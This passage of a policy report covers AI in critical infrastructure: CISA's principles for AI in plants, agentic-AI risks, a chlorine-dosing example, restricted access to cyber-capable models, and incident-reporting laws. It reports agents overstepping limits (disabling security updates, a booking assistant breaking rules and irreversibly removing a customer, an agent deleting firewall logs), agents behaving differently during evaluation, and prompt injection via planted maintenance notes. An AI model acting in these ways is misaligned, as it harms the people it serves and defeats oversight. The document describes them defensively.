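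| Advising control-room staff | Someone takes a wrong action or overlooks a real fault | That person's judgement and the other instruments |
| Adjusting equipment directly | The process changes at once | Limits built into the plant |

Depending on the equipment, AI that makes forecasts can pose more risk than AI that controls machinery. A poor forecast in a severe cold spell could contribute to a blackout, while a model that controls one ventilation fan may do little harm. CISA and its partners still urge particular caution with AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before staff know about it.

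Direct control by AI still seems to be rare, though the water industry is working on it. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* describes a project to test a model that controls disinfection at a wastewater plant. Another company is marketing control software that keeps learning while a plant runs, according to Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*.

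An LLM can also influence a plant without being connected to it. *CISA Issues New AI Security Guidance for Critical Infrastructure* (Robb, 2026) reports that staff at pipelines, power plants and utilities widely use ChatGPT, and that where employers ban it, people look things up on their phones. An engineer who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar alarm may act on the answer, and the plant will have no record of where the idea came from.

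### Four principles for plants

The first principle in the December 2025 guidance is to understand AI, particularly how it fails. A model can become less accurate as the plant changes, a problem engineers call drift. For example, a model trained on a pump's vibrations may give wrong results after workers fit a new motor. Staff also need to know how to check the model's output against another source, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of the machine.

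False alarms are a less obvious problem. The agencies want operators to compare how often a model raises false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a model checks 1,000 pumps a day, and an average of one is about to fail. If the model catches 95% of failing pumps and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones, it will raise about 21 alarms a day, only one of them real. Staff who find nothing wrong 20 times a day may start ignoring the alarms.

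The second principle is to decide whether the plant needs AI at all. Operators should first consider whether an established technology would do the job. The agencies give an invented example of a company that wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and it requires false alarms to be rare. The only risk the example lists is that staff might replace equipment too early. A missed failure could be much worse, so a real assessment should also state how many failures the model may miss.

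The operator also has to decide what data to share. Network diagrams and descriptions of safety logic stay useful to attackers for years. A pressure reading normally matters only briefly, but a model trained on such readings may preserve patterns from them for much longer.

Under the third principle, governance and assurance, the operator decides who is responsible for the model and tests it in stages. Engineers begin with simple simulations, move on to realistic equipment that is not running the plant, and only then try the model in production. The operator should also set thresholds for going back to a system without AI. International technical standards for AI offer little guidance because they mostly concern office-style IT. AI also may not meet the strict safety certifications that plants require.

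The fourth principle covers oversight and failure. The operator lists every AI component and everything that relies on it, logs the AI's inputs and outputs, and keeps people involved in critical decisions. It also updates its emergency procedures to cover the new ways the plant can fail and how to bypass the AI. The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety."

### Why language models should not make safety decisions

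The agencies write that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. One reason is that an LLM can produce a plausible but false reading or explanation. Developers also usually build some randomness into its answers, so the same inputs may lead to different decisions. If something goes wrong, investigators may be unable to work out why the model made a particular decision. Researchers are developing tools to explain models' decisions, but CISA and its partners call it an open question whether these would be good enough for OT.

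LLMs are also vulnerable to the hidden instructions that the FBI warned about in December. Kate, a technical director at the British NCSC who gives only her first name, told Powell in an interview for the professional body BCS that LLMs do not fundamentally distinguish between data and instructions. A line planted in maintenance notes could therefore influence an LLM's decision to shut down a boiler.

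LLMs have improved since December 2025, and a newer one would probably invent fewer readings. But a more accurate model may still follow a hidden instruction, and its owner cannot show a safety inspector exactly how it reaches a decision. A conventional shutdown system is much easier to check because it follows fixed rules, such as closing a valve at a set pressure, and an engineer can test each one.

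### What changes with an AI agent

A predictive model takes a fixed kind of input and returns a fixed kind of output, such as the chance that a pump will fail this month. An agent receives a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. It may search files, run programs, send messages or create other agents to do part of the work. An operator therefore has to consider everything the agent's access would let it do, as well as its assigned task.

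Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, sorts the risks into five categories:

| Category | How the risk arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task requires | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Developers set up the agent insecurely | The system checks the agent's permissions only at start-up, so the agent can go on using access it should no longer have |
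| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended | An agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Connected agents and tools pass errors to each other | One agent invents a result after a tool fails, and other agents treat it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and their logs do not show where the mistake began |

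Many of the remedies involve permissions. Each agent should have its own identity, the minimum access for its task, and passwords or keys that expire quickly. The system should check the agent's authority at every important action, and the agent should not be able to expand its own permissions or alter its logs. In one of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because it has broad access to the company's files. An agent with access only to the patching system could not have deleted them, no matter who asked.

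The agencies also want people, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. These should include any action that could do great harm or would be hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. In a follow-up notice in July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended ways to interrupt or halt an agent while it works. In October, American agencies added ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

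A minor incident in August 2026 shows why it matters whether an action can be reversed. An AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of an agent achieving its goal in an unintended way. An agent told to reduce alarms in a control room might take a similar shortcut by raising the threshold at which they sound.

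The May guidance is for IT environments and refers operators to the December 2025 principles for OT. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet the agencies write in its introduction that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and support "mission-critical capabilities", which suggests some organisations have already gone further than the agencies advise. The agencies also warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so a good test result is weaker evidence for an agent than for a simple predictive model, and strict permissions matter more.

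### The 2024 division of responsibilities

An operator cannot follow all this advice alone, because other companies usually build the model and may also host it. In November 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a voluntary framework that divides responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure among five groups. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) summarises its main recommendations:

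- Cloud and computing providers should check their hardware and software suppliers, manage flaws, test their systems and encrypt customers' data.
- AI developers should test for bias, vulnerabilities and ways the model can fail. They should also support independent assessments of models that pose a heightened risk to infrastructure.
- Operators should secure the AI systems they use and be open with the public about how they use AI to provide services.

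The other two groups are the public sector and civil society, such as non-profits, unions and universities. DHS considers all five groups under the same headings: securing environments, responsible design, data governance, safe deployment, and monitoring. For example, a university might test whether a type of model still works when sensors are faulty, and a city might monitor how well a model performs at its own waterworks.

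The DHS framework was never binding, whereas the EU AI Act sets legal requirements for AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure. DHS intended to keep updating the framework, according to WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024). But on 7 March 2025 it abolished its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which it had consulted in developing the framework. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) does not withdraw the framework, so it is unclear what status the framework now has and who would update it.

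It is also unclear whether any organisation has used the framework. IBM's *DHS* quotes the company's chief executive calling it "a powerful tool", but this endorsement does not show that anyone has used it.

### A model that sets the chlorine dose

Suppose a water company wants a model to set the chlorine dose at its treatment works. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much can make the water unsafe to drink. The works already has a controller that raises the dose when more water flows through, then corrects it using a chlorine sensor further along the pipe. Water takes half an hour to reach that sensor, so the correction comes late. A model could adjust the dose sooner by detecting that the river has turned muddy after a storm.

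The company should first find out whether something simpler would work, such as a fixed rule that raises the dose when the water gets cloudy. If a trial shows that a model does clearly better, the company should choose a small predictive model rather than an LLM.

Getting a model's decision back into the plant is harder than getting data out to the model. CISA and its partners prefer the plant to send data out without giving the AI system a permanent way in. This works well if the model only gives advice. Readings leave the plant through a one-way link, the model calculates a dose on a computer in the office network, and an operator enters it by hand. If the model adjusts the dose itself, it needs a route to the controller. The company could run the model on a computer inside the plant network, with no internet connection, and let it change only the requested dose. Staff would then have to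 check each model update and bring it in by hand.

The controller should enforce limits that the model cannot change. Suppose the dose is 2.0 milligrams per litre, and the controller keeps it between 1.0 and 3.0 and changes it by at most 0.1 every five minutes. If a faulty model output 10, the dose would take 50 minutes to reach 3.0 and would stop there, giving staff time to notice the fault.

The same limits would slow a correct response. If muddy water needed a dose of 2.8, the controller would take 40 minutes to reach it. The limits also cannot catch a wrong value that looks normal. If the model kept outputting 2.0 during the storm, the controller would accept it and the water would get too little chlorine. The company therefore needs a chlorine alarm that does not depend on the model, and staff need a way to raise the dose faster in an emergency.

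If the model stops sending values, or its sensors disagree, the controller should return to its old program. Operators should run the old program regularly, perhaps one day a month, to check that it still works. If it fails too, staff can take over by hand, but many operators could not keep this up for long. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours.

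The company could test the model in four stages:

1. Run it on several years of past readings, including storms.
2. Connect it to a spare controller and a simulated plant, and make some of the sensors fail.
3. Let it recommend doses at the real works while the old program stays in charge.
4. Let it adjust the dose within narrow limits while staff watch, then widen the limits gradually.

Rare conditions are the hardest to test. To be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than one heavy storm in ten, the company would need to see it handle 29 storms without a failure (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05). With six such storms a year, that would take almost five years. Simulated storms can shorten the wait, but only if they resemble real ones. If the model keeps learning, the version in use may no longer be the version that passed, so the company could stop it from learning between tests.

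The contract should require the supplier to explain where the model runs, list the software components in the product, and state what the supplier does with the plant's data. It should also require the supplier to warn the company if it learns that the AI can give improper advice, and to let staff switch the AI features off. CISA and its partners recommend all of these terms. The company should add one more, requiring the supplier to announce any change to the model early enough for staff to repeat the tests.

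### Small buyers and closed models

The guidance does not require the water company to take these precautions; the December document states that all actions under it are voluntary. The model might lower the company's next chemical bill, but the spare controller and the months of testing would bring no return unless something went wrong.

WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) passed the principles on to water utilities the day after publication. Many small utilities will struggle to apply them. The agencies expect senior leaders, plant engineers, AI experts and a cybersecurity team to govern the model together, but a waterworks with five employees may have no specialists in AI or security. Robb quotes a product manager at the security firm NCC Group who expects gaps in OT teams' AI skills to be a major challenge. A utility that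 cannot test a model, or cannot run the plant without it, should use the model only for advice or not at all.

Even a large company may be unable to inspect a model it buys, because the supplier can treat it as a trade secret. A list of software components helps staff find known flaws, but it does not show how the model will behave in a storm. Access to the model's weights would not reveal much either, since even its developers may not be able to explain its decisions. Testing the model's behaviour is more useful, although the tests cover only the situations that testers thought of. Kate told Powell that testing every capability or vulnerability is unrealistic, and that designers should make sure any failure stays contained. The limits in the chlorine controller contain failures without anyone having to understand the model.

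A small buyer also has little power to demand better contract terms. Several utilities could negotiate together and share the cost of an independent test. They would still need to repeat part of the test at each site, because a model that works with one river may fail with another.

### When staff trust the model too much

Both sets of guidance rely heavily on people to catch the AI's mistakes. But CISA and its partners warn that staff who depend on AI can lose their manual skills and pay less attention to the plant. This safeguard may therefore weaken the longer the AI works well. Kate similarly told Powell that "simply clicking 'approve' without understanding" does not really reduce the risk.

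If the chlorine model recommends a dose every half hour and one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, an operator who has to approve each one will see a dangerous recommendation about once every three weeks. After approving roughly 1,000 good recommendations, few people could check the next one as carefully as they checked the first.

The company could require staff approval only when the model proposes an unusually large change, so that staff have fewer decisions to make and more time for each. This would not help when the model wrongly leaves the dose unchanged, which is another reason to have the independent alarm. Staff could also estimate the right dose from the sensor readings before they see the model's answer.

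The company could test whether staff approval works by including wrong recommendations in simulator exercises and counting how many of them staff reject. If staff approve 19 out of 20, the approval step offers almost no protection, and the company should let the model control only what the plant's other safeguards can keep safe.

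## AI as a defensive tool and who gets access to it

CISA and its partners want plants to keep language models away from safety decisions, but the models can help defend a plant by searching its software for flaws and reading security alerts faster than its staff can. The strongest models are also the best at breaking into systems, so their developers, and for a time the US government, have limited who can use them.

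### What defenders use AI for

The best-documented use is finding flaws in a company's own code. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes AI agents that check new code for weaknesses and quickly fix them. Companies need such checks more as AI writes more of their code. Some experts warn that over 10% of AI-generated code introduces new flaws.

US security agencies said in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos had found exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government systems within a few hours, according to Euronews (2026). CSIS goes further and writes that the model was reportedly able to breach the most sensitive classified systems. These are different achievements, since a flaw may not allow a breach. It is also hard to tell how much of the result was due to the model and how much to weak security without knowing how long a skilled human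 team would have needed on the same systems.

Defenders also use AI to sort alerts. Suppose a hospital's security software raises 600 alerts a day, two of them real, and an analyst needs five minutes to check each one. An analyst who picked alerts at random could check 96 in an eight-hour shift and would miss 84% of the real ones, on average. If a model closes 540 alerts and passes on 60, the analyst can check them all in five hours. Even if the model wrongly closes 5% of the real alerts, the hospital would miss one every ten days on average.

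The hospital would have trouble checking that 5% figure. Only about one in 5,400 closed alerts would be a real attack, so someone who rechecked 20 a day would find one about every nine months. The hospital would learn more by staging harmless test attacks and counting how many the model passes on.

Fixing flaws is harder to automate than finding them, because someone has to test each fix. The European Commission thinks AI's ability to find flaws is improving faster than its ability to repair them, which favours attackers. Anthropic's backlog of unfixed flaws supports this view.

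CSIS also suggests using AI to train security workers on scenarios based on real threats. For instance, an agent could play the intruder in a copy of the network and change its approach when staff block it. After a real incident, AI can draft the report.

CSIS found that the strongest results for defensive AI tools still come from controlled tests or pilots, so there is little evidence of how much they reduce successful attacks across a whole sector. These tools are also vulnerable to hidden instructions, so a tool that sorts alerts should not also be able to switch off the firewall.

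### What agencies use and what they recommend

Agencies have said much more about how operators should use AI than about their own results with it. The European Commission wants operators to start using models already available to them, including open-source ones, to find flaws and detect attacks. It also encourages member states to use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security providers, for scanning and automated penetration testing.

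The agencies' own use is at an earlier stage. ENISA was testing two frontier models in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. In the US, CISA is moving its system for handling reports of software flaws to a more automated platform called VINCE-NT (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*), which could help it handle the large number of AI-written reports.

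### Project Glasswing

Structured access means releasing a powerful model to selected users under conditions, before or instead of general release. The best-known example is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 along with Claude Mythos Preview. More than forty organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, took part and could use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that Anthropic cited the potential for misuse as the reason for the limits and did not intend to release the preview generally.

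These five participants matter to infrastructure mainly as suppliers. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every hospital and power company that installs the patch benefits. A hospital with its own access to Mythos could protect mainly itself, so starting with suppliers was a sensible way to use limited access. But suppliers cannot find mistakes in a waterworks' own control program or firewall rules. None of the five is known for making the controllers that run pumps and turbines, although other participants may cover some of that gap.

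European institutions initially had no access to Mythos. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in systems that European banks, governments and infrastructure providers use every day. No European institution could see the findings. Britain was better placed because its AI Security Institute was already testing the model in April.

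The Europeans had good reason to worry, but seeing the findings is different from using the model. A European bank has a weak claim to the technical details of an unfixed flaw in someone else's product, because each additional person who knows about the flaw could leak it. The bank would still benefit from a warning to prepare for an urgent patch. It has a stronger claim to use the model on its own code, which nobody else will check.

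ENISA's entry into the programme was slow. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had decided to let the agency join. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that ENISA did not yet have active access and that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards. Euronews wrote on 7 July that the agency had gained restricted access, but this may have referred to the offer. The Commission did not confirm until 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, a later model. Selected partners had by then been using it for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA still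 did not have the newest version, Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic widened access for other defenders in August. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, describes integrations that bring Mythos 5 into security partners' products and a larger verification programme for security users. Anthropic also offered open-source developers $35 million in usage credits to fix flaws and improve the security of critical infrastructure, though the credits do not pay for maintainers' time.

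### OpenAI's more open approach

OpenAI also restricted its strongest cyber tools at first, but it moved faster than Anthropic in Europe. While Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions use Mythos, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, saying it wanted to help protect "the institutions, the utilities, the important infrastructure components of Europe", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The week before, Anthropic had declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber before it received Mythos 5. It then also received GPT-6 Astra.

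OpenAI released GPT-5.5 generally and kept a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for trusted users, while Anthropic at first restricted the whole of Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's arrangement with Fable 5, a model for general use with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026).

Legitimate defenders need special access because safeguards cannot easily distinguish them from attackers. An engineer who wants to know whether a flaw is dangerous may ask a model to write an exploit for it, and a criminal would make the same request. Verifying a user's identity helps, but it does not prove their intent, and a criminal could steal a trusted user's account. The developer therefore still has to monitor how people use the model after granting them access.

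### The US order of June 2026

President Trump tried to organise defensive access with an executive order on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would expand AI-enabled defences and make security tools easier to get for users such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools could include frontier models "where appropriate". CISA issued its new patching directive eight days after the order, but it sets deadlines for federal agencies and does not provide small utilities with models or the staff to use them.

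The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified process for testing their cyber capabilities. The government can then have up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

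Early access lets agencies find weaknesses in their own systems and learn what attackers may soon be able to do. But the 30 days of early access come before trusted partners get the model, so a company that makes hospital software could have to wait while the government tests the model. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both helps fix software flaws and uses them for spying. It kept the flaw behind WannaCry secret for years. The order limits use and disclosure under early access, but the effect of those limits depends on how strict they are.

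The framework was due by 1 August. CSIS supports a 30-day review and wants it to be as transparent as possible, so that developers can predict it and outsiders can trust it. But in early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that administration officials were withholding details.

CISA's role has also become less certain. The order gave it a part in the framework, but it was missing from the White House's later AI task force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). CISA has long-standing relationships with infrastructure operators, so a task force without it may have trouble reaching them.

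### Gold Eagle

The most visible result of the order is Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline, and said the clearinghouse had already begun collecting and ranking flaws. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) run it with companies and open-source groups.

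Suppose two banks and an AI company all find the same flaw in a file-transfer program. Without coordination, the program's maker may get three reports and have to work out that they describe one problem. Gold Eagle is meant to combine such reports, confirm the flaw and judge how urgent it is. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), it then sends selected flaws to VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University platform where researchers and software makers arrange repairs. VINCE has been in use since 2020, so the new part is mainly the AI-assisted sorting beforehand. CISA's move to VINCE-NT could change that route.

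Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but cannot order companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not specified which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data. The data needs protection because a collection of serious, unfixed flaws would be extremely valuable to a hostile state.

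By 29 July the government had still not published instructions for companies that wanted to take part. K&L Gates, a law firm, warned them not to assume that existing legal protections for sharing threat information would cover reports sent through a university-run platform. A cautious utility might therefore wait for its lawyers' approval before reporting a discovery, which would defeat the purpose of a fast clearinghouse.

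Experts told Geller that the government's promises were overblown, although they thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). Even that would help a small utility, which could ignore thousands of flaws if the clearinghouse reliably picked out the few that threaten water controllers. To show that this works, the government could publish how long serious flaws take to go from first report to patch, and how many affected operators install the patch.

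Companies are building their own clearinghouses for open-source software. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy (2026) lists the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Project Lightwell from IBM, Red Hat and Palo Alto Networks. Their backers intend them to work together. A clearinghouse is supposed to prevent duplicate reports, but if these don't coordinate, maintainers could get the same report from several of them.

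### Nineteen days without two models

The June order specifically avoids creating a licensing requirement for new models. But on 12 June, ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department invoked export controls and forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). These were presumably Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched on 9 June. Euronews links the controls to fears about what Mythos could do in the wrong hands.

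The effect on a foreign defender depended on how much it already relied on the models. A bank partway through a scan of its payment software would have kept the list of flaws it had found but lost the tool it was using to test repairs. Nineteen days without access is more than six times the three-day deadline that CISA sets for the most urgent flaws, and criminals using open-weight models were unaffected during that time. ENISA probably lost little directly, since it had no active access at the start of June.

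The withdrawal may have done more harm to trust than to security. A foreign utility now has to assume that the US government could cut off a model it relies on overnight. It can prepare by keeping records of its findings outside the model, having a second model ready, and making sure staff can sort alerts without either. These precautions cost money, and a weaker backup may miss flaws that the first model would find.

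Lawfare's article also describes the combination of export controls and supposedly voluntary access as a licensing system in practice. A developer that has seen the government force a rival to withdraw its models has a strong reason to cooperate with a review, even if no rule requires it to.

### The European Action Plan

The Commission published its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence on 7 July, six days after the models returned. It had been under pressure to act since April, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks the export controls added urgency. The plan contains nine key actions but no new legislation, and The Record points out that it has no legal force of its own.

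Its central proposal is a European blueprint for structured access, which would be voluntary for developers. The Commission complains that developers, often outside Europe, decide who gets access to a model without making their criteria clear. The blueprint is meant to set out criteria for different groups, such as public authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers. It would also include security conditions and a simpler way for eligible organisations to get access.

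The blueprint should also cover what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws a model. At best, a contingency plan can help defenders switch quickly to another model, so its value depends on what else is available. The Commission will explore buying access jointly with member states. This could give them more bargaining power and better contract terms, but no contract would override a US export control.

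A European frontier model would be a more lasting answer. The Commission estimates that Europe would need to invest hundreds of billions of euros to develop its own frontier capabilities. It has set aside €200 million for AI-powered cybersecurity research and development under the current EU budget. Some companies are already turning to European developers. The French bank BNP Paribas has expanded its partnership with Paris-based Mistral AI, according to heise online.

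Several of the other actions would help defenders use whatever models they can get:

- The secure testing platform would let operators try AI on simulated infrastructure without endangering real equipment. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre would mostly adapt existing cyber ranges. Participants would bring their own access to a model and pay their own costs, so the platform would not help a utility that has no access in the first place.
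- The evaluation capacity would test the risks of frontier models independently, including before release. Most leading organisations that do this work are outside the EU.
- The open-source campaign would match important software projects with sponsors that can lend them skilled people or AI tools. The Commission cites a survey by the software security firm Black Duck in which 89% of energy companies' codebases contained open-source flaws of high or critical risk.
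- The challenge on automated repair would support an AI system that helps security teams from the discovery of a flaw to its repair, and test it in realistic conditions.

The open-source campaign could do the most for the least money, because it offers maintainers people as well as tools. The repair challenge addresses the right problem, but it starts at the end of 2026 and is unlikely to produce a dependable tool in time for the open-weight models the NCSC expects in 2027.

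| Action | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance on AI-powered threats | From the third quarter of 2026 | ENISA published a paper on frontier AI in July |
| Blueprint for structured access | Fourth quarter of 2026 | No sign of publication |
| Secure testing platform | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Unclear |
| Pilot of the open-source campaign | Fourth quarter of 2026 | No sign of a launch |
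| Challenge on automated repair | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Unclear |
| Training modules on AI for security staff | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Unclear |
| Evaluation capacity | 2027 | Not yet due |

The Commission has until 31 December to meet the fourth-quarter deadlines. Even if it publishes the blueprint on time, developers will decide whether to use it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that separate European and American processes could make developers go through two sets of checks and delay access for defenders. The G7 countries discussed a shared framework for "trusted partners" at their June summit, but they had announced no concrete progress when the Center published its analysis in July.

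Since 2 August, the European Commission has been able to request access to the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them under the AI Act, and it can fine companies that break the Act's rules on serious risks. A Commission spokesperson had said in the spring that it would use the access power to get Mythos if necessary. That power lets officials examine a model's risks, but it does not entitle a Spanish hospital to use the model on its own network.

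### Does restricting the models help?

The main argument for restricting access is that it gives defenders a head start. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, so general release in April would have given criminals a tool they could not otherwise have had for some time. Software makers used the delay to find and fix flaws. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit this argument, since the FBI found that ARTEX users mostly chose cheap Chinese models. However, they may have chosen those models for their price and might not have paid for Mythos even if it had been available.

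Anthropic's restriction of access does less against states that can build similar models themselves. CSIS reports that most assessments expect China to match the new models' cyber capabilities in slightly less than a year, if it has not already done so. Criminals can also get around this restriction by buying illegally resold access, as the NCSC has seen them do with other models.

Defenders who wait for access lose part of their head start on attackers. ENISA got Mythos 5 three months after the first partners, and a plant could easily have missed a maintenance window in that time. If open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, as AISI found for GLM-5.2, the wait used up 43% to 75% of the time before attackers could expect a similar model. On ENISA's own estimate of nine to twelve months, it used up 25% to 33%.

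The Commission and the developers disagree less than this suggests. The Commission accepts that safety can justify limits on access, and mainly objects to unclear criteria and delay. Developers could address much of that objection by publishing their criteria, deciding applications by a fixed date, and explaining refusals, without releasing their strongest models to everyone. They would have to keep some details secret so that criminals could not tailor their applications, but a water company should at least be able to find out whether it is eligible.

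Even a quick decision on access would not be enough for a village waterworks, because it has nobody who can use Mythos well. Every extra account is also another one that criminals could steal. A security company could use the model on behalf of 200 such utilities, check the findings and help with repairs. The developer would then have to vet one organisation instead of 200. But an intruder at the security company might learn the flaws of all 200 utilities at once, so the company would need to keep each client's results separate and delete them when it no longer needed them.

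## Legal duties, incident reporting and agency staffing

Most of the guidance that agencies give operators about AI is voluntary, including the five actions that the Five Eyes agencies recommend and CISA's principles for AI in plants. The laws that bind operators contain little about AI because most of them predate the current models. They require operators to manage risks to their computer systems and report serious incidents. Those reports could give agencies the figures they lack on AI-assisted attacks, but only if the agencies have enough staff to read them.

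### How advice becomes binding

Britain's Cyber Assessment Framework shows how guidance can gain legal weight. The NCSC wrote it as a list of outcomes, such as knowing who can log in to critical systems, and assessors grade an operator on each one. Operators of essential services have a legal duty to take appropriate security measures, and regulators use the framework, which isn't itself law, to judge whether they have. A water company with poor grades may have to explain them to the Drinking Water Inspectorate.

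The NCSC gave AI-related risks more attention in version 4.0 of its Cyber Assessment Framework, published in August 2025. Because regulators use the framework to assess operators, the NCSC can change what they look for without waiting for Parliament, which is useful when AI models improve within months. CISA has no comparable route to most private operators, and its June 2026 patching directive does not bind them.

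### What the main laws require

| Law | Who must comply | First report due | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | 24 hours | At least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for "essential" organisations |
| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers, exchanges and other financial firms | 4 hours after rating an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | Each country decides |
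| Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (UK) | Operators of essential services and some digital providers | 72 hours | £17 million |
| Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (Australia) | Those responsible for critical assets in 11 sectors | 12 hours for the most serious incidents, 72 for others | Under A$100,000 for a company that fails to report |
| Cybersecurity Act 2018 (Singapore) | Owners of computer systems that the regulator has designated | 2 hours | S$100,000, two years in prison, or both, for failing to report |
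| Active cyber defence law of 2025 (Japan) | Designated infrastructure companies | Detailed rules set the limit | ¥2 million for defying an order to report |
| CIRCIA (US), not yet in effect | Many organisations in the 16 sectors | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | No direct fine, but CISA can issue a subpoena and go to court |

None of these laws sets a separate security duty for AI. The preamble to NIS2 mentions AI mainly as a tool that defenders should use. The directive's binding articles require measures such as access control, backups, staff training and checks on suppliers, and make senior managers responsible for approving them. An organization that gives an AI agent access to far more files than it needs could breach the access-control duty, even though the directive never mentions agents.

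The European Commission argues that NIS2 and DORA are robust to new technology "if implemented effectively". This is a fair defence of general wording, since a law written about the AI of 2022 would already look dated. But implementation has been a weak point, as many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for writing NIS2 into national law. General wording also gives supervisors few specific criteria. For example, an inspector can ask who has access to a model, but NIS2 contains no test for whether the model works during a storm.

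Financial firms follow DORA instead of the equivalent parts of NIS2. DORA is more demanding and requires the most important firms to hire testers to imitate real attackers at least once every three years. Three years is a long gap given how quickly AI is improving. If AISI's 4.7-month doubling time held, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow about 200-fold between tests.

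DORA also lets European authorities oversee technology suppliers that many financial firms share. They can fine a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it fails to cooperate, for up to six months. In November 2025 they named the first 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of the 19 is mainly a developer of frontier models, although banks may use such models through the cloud companies on the list.

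### Britain's unfinished bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend the UK's 2018 regulations to cover more companies, require more reports, and give regulators and ministers more power. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* calls it the first major overhaul of the country's cybersecurity legislation in almost a decade. The Bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

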